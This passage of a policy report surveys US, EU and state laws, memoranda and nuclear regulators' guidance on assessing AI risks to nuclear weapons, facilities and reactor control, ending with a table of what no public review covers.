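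Biden's order told agencies that regulate critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI every year. It only "encouraged" independent regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to contribute.

### What became of the recommendations

The recommendations were not binding. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would try to carry them out through existing government groups and include AI in its regular threat assessments. Callahan said her office was not initially asking for new regulations but might if it found gaps.

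President Trump revoked the order behind the report on 20 January 2025, though the report remained public. Three days later he told officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026).

Congress then eliminated the office itself in the department's spending law for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The office's staff had already fallen from 223 in 2024 to 137 in March 2026. Coyle (2026) explains in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that other parts of the department took over its work, such as radiation detection at borders, and that a coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led it. Coyle thinks some of the moves make sense but expects the work to have much less influence.

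The money for assessing CBRN risks went to the office of the department's secretary, so someone there could still carry out the plan to include AI, but it is unclear whether anyone is.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that revived the idea of testing models before release, but in a narrower form. Developers can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the framework is for assessing cyber capabilities. Such assessments could help protect nuclear sites from AI-assisted hacking, but they would not show whether a model could help engineers build a nuclear weapon.

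### Secret tests of nuclear risk

The most serious official attempt to test models on nuclear questions came from the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It gave unclassified safety testing to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, except for testing of nuclear risk, which it gave to the Department of Energy. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, the NNSA, was to do most of the work.

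NSM-25 required the department to seek to develop "rapid systematic testing" of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks within 120 days. Testers would have access to classified information and use both automated tests and human red teams. They would also examine open-weight models and test whether modifying models made them more capable. The department would have to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of a company making it available.

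At least once a year, the department was to send the president a summary of its findings, say whether any problems needed correcting, and comment on whether its methods were good enough. The last requirement was sensible because a low score on a poor test shows little.

In some ways this plan was better than anything a company could have done alone. But the memorandum made testing voluntary, so companies could refuse to hand over a model, and it did not require the department to publish anything. It directed the tests at what a model might help someone do, and left each agency to evaluate the AI it wanted to use. A model could therefore pass the NNSA's tests and still be a poor choice for an early-warning system.

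The National Nuclear Security Administration seems to have lacked the AI infrastructure to evaluate models quickly for nuclear security threats. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* gives this as one reason the agency requested about $28 million. The money was also for emergency response systems, including one that monitors wildfires.

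NSM-25 outlasted Biden's executive order by more than a year, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it and its "associated guidance" in June 2026. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons or require anyone to test models for nuclear risk. It calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain such a requirement.

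The NNSA does not need a presidential order to continue testing AI models. Salem (2025), in *Morning Briefing*, reports that the agency's work with Anthropic began before NSM-25 and was still going on in August 2025. However, the NNSA may no longer be required to test new models promptly and report on them every year.

Guidance that accompanied NSM-25 also barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The new memorandum probably rescinds this too, although the wider American pledges of human control do not depend on the rule.

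NSPM-11 requires AI used for national security to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct problems as needed. That standard is reasonable for software that schedules repairs, but in a warning system people might have only a few minutes to correct a false assessment before a leader acted on it.

### What the law asks of AI developers

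The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must always assess whether a model would make it much easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office.

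The code's wording covers accidents as well as attacks. It also requires developers to assess whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. These duties cover advice to weapons programmes and some of the help AI could give saboteurs. But a developer can assess only the uses it can foresee, and may know very little about how a particular power station uses its model.

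California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, which include giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

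The law does not count information that is available in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. This exception is close to the idea of uplift. It would cover a crude bomb design that can be found in a library, but not a diagnosis of faulty centrifuges based on a government's own data.

It is less clear whether helping with centrifuges counts as helping to "create" a weapon. The definition also fits secret proliferation awkwardly, because a state that built ten bombs with AI's help and never used them would have caused no deaths, even though its neighbours might be in much greater danger.

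The law may not cover some sabotage of reactors either. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a person directed the model step by step in an attack on a reactor, that part of the definition would not seem to apply, and a damaged reactor is not obviously a radiological weapon. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which would include most military uses.

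New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, and amendments have brought it closer to California's law. However, New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These laws mostly require companies to explain and follow their own methods. They do not prescribe a test for nuclear risk or set a score that would be too high. A company that considers nuclear risk impossible to measure without classified information can say so in its published framework, as OpenAI has done.

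The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments and several international organisations, reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Its chapter on weapons covers biological and chemical weapons, and the report has no chapter on nuclear weapons. It also covers cyberattacks and unreliable AI in general, which matter to nuclear plants too. The emphasis is understandable because much more evidence has been published about biology, but a government that relied on the report would learn little about how much AI could help a nuclear weapons programme.

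### What nuclear regulators have examined

Nuclear regulators have concentrated on AI in civilian plants. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an AI strategic plan that runs to 2027. The plan mainly covers preparing the Commission's staff to review AI, but it also sets out four levels of AI use.

| Level | Who decides | Could the AI affect safety, security or control? |
|---|---|---|
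| 1. Insight | People, with AI helping to improve efficiency or do office work | No |
| 2. Collaboration | People, after checking the AI's recommendation | Yes, through the person |
| 3. Operation | The AI, with people supervising | Yes |
| 4. Fully autonomous | The AI, without human oversight | Yes |

Regulators need to examine AI much more closely at level 2 than at level 1, but the same tool can move between the two. An assistant that finds documents would normally be at level 1. If it gave a technician an outdated limit for a pump, and the technician used that limit, the assistant would have affected safety without having been approved for that purpose.

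In a 2024 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Southwest Research Institute found gaps in the regulatory guides. Some were written on the assumption that a person would carry out certain actions, and others, on testing and training, do not account for AI. AI in American reactors is still regulated, because companies have to meet the same safety rules whether or not a system uses it.

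The most important of these is probably the separation rule, which requires the protection system to still meet its requirements for reliability and independence if any single part of the control system fails. The IAEA's safety standards similarly require designers to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. A company that proposed an AI controller would therefore have to show that the controller's mistakes could not disable the protection system.

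Putting AI inside the protection system would be much harder. The company would need to show that the system responds correctly and quickly enough to every accident in the safety analysis, and to consider whether one software fault could disable several backup channels at once. Showing that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, by the rule of three.

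American rules also allow only licensed operators to use the controls that directly change a reactor's power. A computer can already adjust the power automatically, but removing most of the crew would require changing rules written for people in a control room.

The rules are weakest where AI affects safety indirectly. An operator can change its plant or procedures without the Commission's prior approval if the change passes certain tests. For example, the change must not create a new type of accident or more than slightly increase the chance that important safety equipment will fail. The operator makes this judgement itself, although inspectors can review it later. An AI model that recommends maintenance might pass because a technician makes the final decision. If technicians came to accept nearly all its recommendations, the original judgement could become wrong without any change to the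 software.

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in September 2024. They advise developers to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how much freedom the AI has to act. A document search tool that has little freedom and would do little harm if it failed needs much less evidence than a controller that moves control rods by itself. The regulators accept that it may be hard to calculate how often an AI component will fail, so they emphasise limiting the damage a failure could do, for instance by surrounding the AI with conventional equipment.

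Surrounding the AI with conventional equipment seems the right approach when it acts as a controller, since engineers can restrict what it can do. This is harder when the AI gives advice, because the harm occurs when a person believes it. The joint principles cover human factors, but they are not binding, and each regulator still decides what evidence to accept.

The IAEA has also published work on AI in nuclear applications and held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025. It can set standards and bring regulators together, but it does not license reactors, and countries can choose how closely to follow its advice on AI.

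American requirements may change soon. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its rules and issue final versions within 18 months. Guerra and Khlaaf consider it dangerous to lower long-established safety practices and thresholds, whether or not AI is used. Some rules may well be unnecessarily slow for a very small reactor. But weakening the rule that separates control from protection would undermine the usual reply to fears about AI controllers, which depends on protection being independent.

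The Commission may also never review some of the most ambitious experiments. It licenses the Purdue reactor where researchers tested remote control, but the Department of Energy authorises the planned MARVEL microreactor. The department has plenty of nuclear expertise, but it is promoting AI in reactors while deciding whether some of those reactors are safe to run. An independent regulator would find it easier to refuse approval.

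### What remains outside public review

The EU's AI Act treats some AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, which could include AI at a nuclear power station. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so France, the EU's only nuclear-armed state, could put AI into its nuclear forces without having to comply with it. The Act excludes these uses because national security remains the responsibility of the EU's members, but the exclusion leaves the kind of AI whose mistakes could do the most harm outside the Act.

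Governments may be reviewing such systems in secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are, or how thoroughly.

The reviews also tend to treat dangers separately. Both cyber officials and nuclear regulators would have reason to examine an attack that corrupted an AI system used by a reactor's operators, but each might assume that the other had done so. The Frontier Model Forum's workshops also left out this kind of attack.

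The table shows how far each review covers the three routes to harm. The last row lists questions that none of the reviews above it answers publicly.

| Review or law | Advice to a weapons programme | Outsiders attacking a facility | AI in operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security CBRN report, 2024 | Yes, but mostly chemical and biological | Little on nuclear sites | No |
| Homeland Security infrastructure guidelines, 2024 | No | In general terms | In general terms, for civilian infrastructure |
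| NNSA tests of AI models | Yes, but results are secret | Not known | No |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes, mainly through cyberattacks | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes, for expert-level help | Partly, mainly if the AI acts without oversight | Very little, and not lawful federal use |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mostly biological and chemical | Cyberattacks in general | Unreliable AI in general |
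| US nuclear regulator's AI plan and gap study | No | Some attention to security | Yes, for civilian reactors |
| US, British and Canadian principles, 2024 | No | Some attention to security | Yes, for civilian nuclear uses |
| **Not covered by any public review above** | How much time AI would save a state | How much AI would help a team trying to defeat a nuclear site's defences | How AI performs in any country's nuclear warning or command systems |
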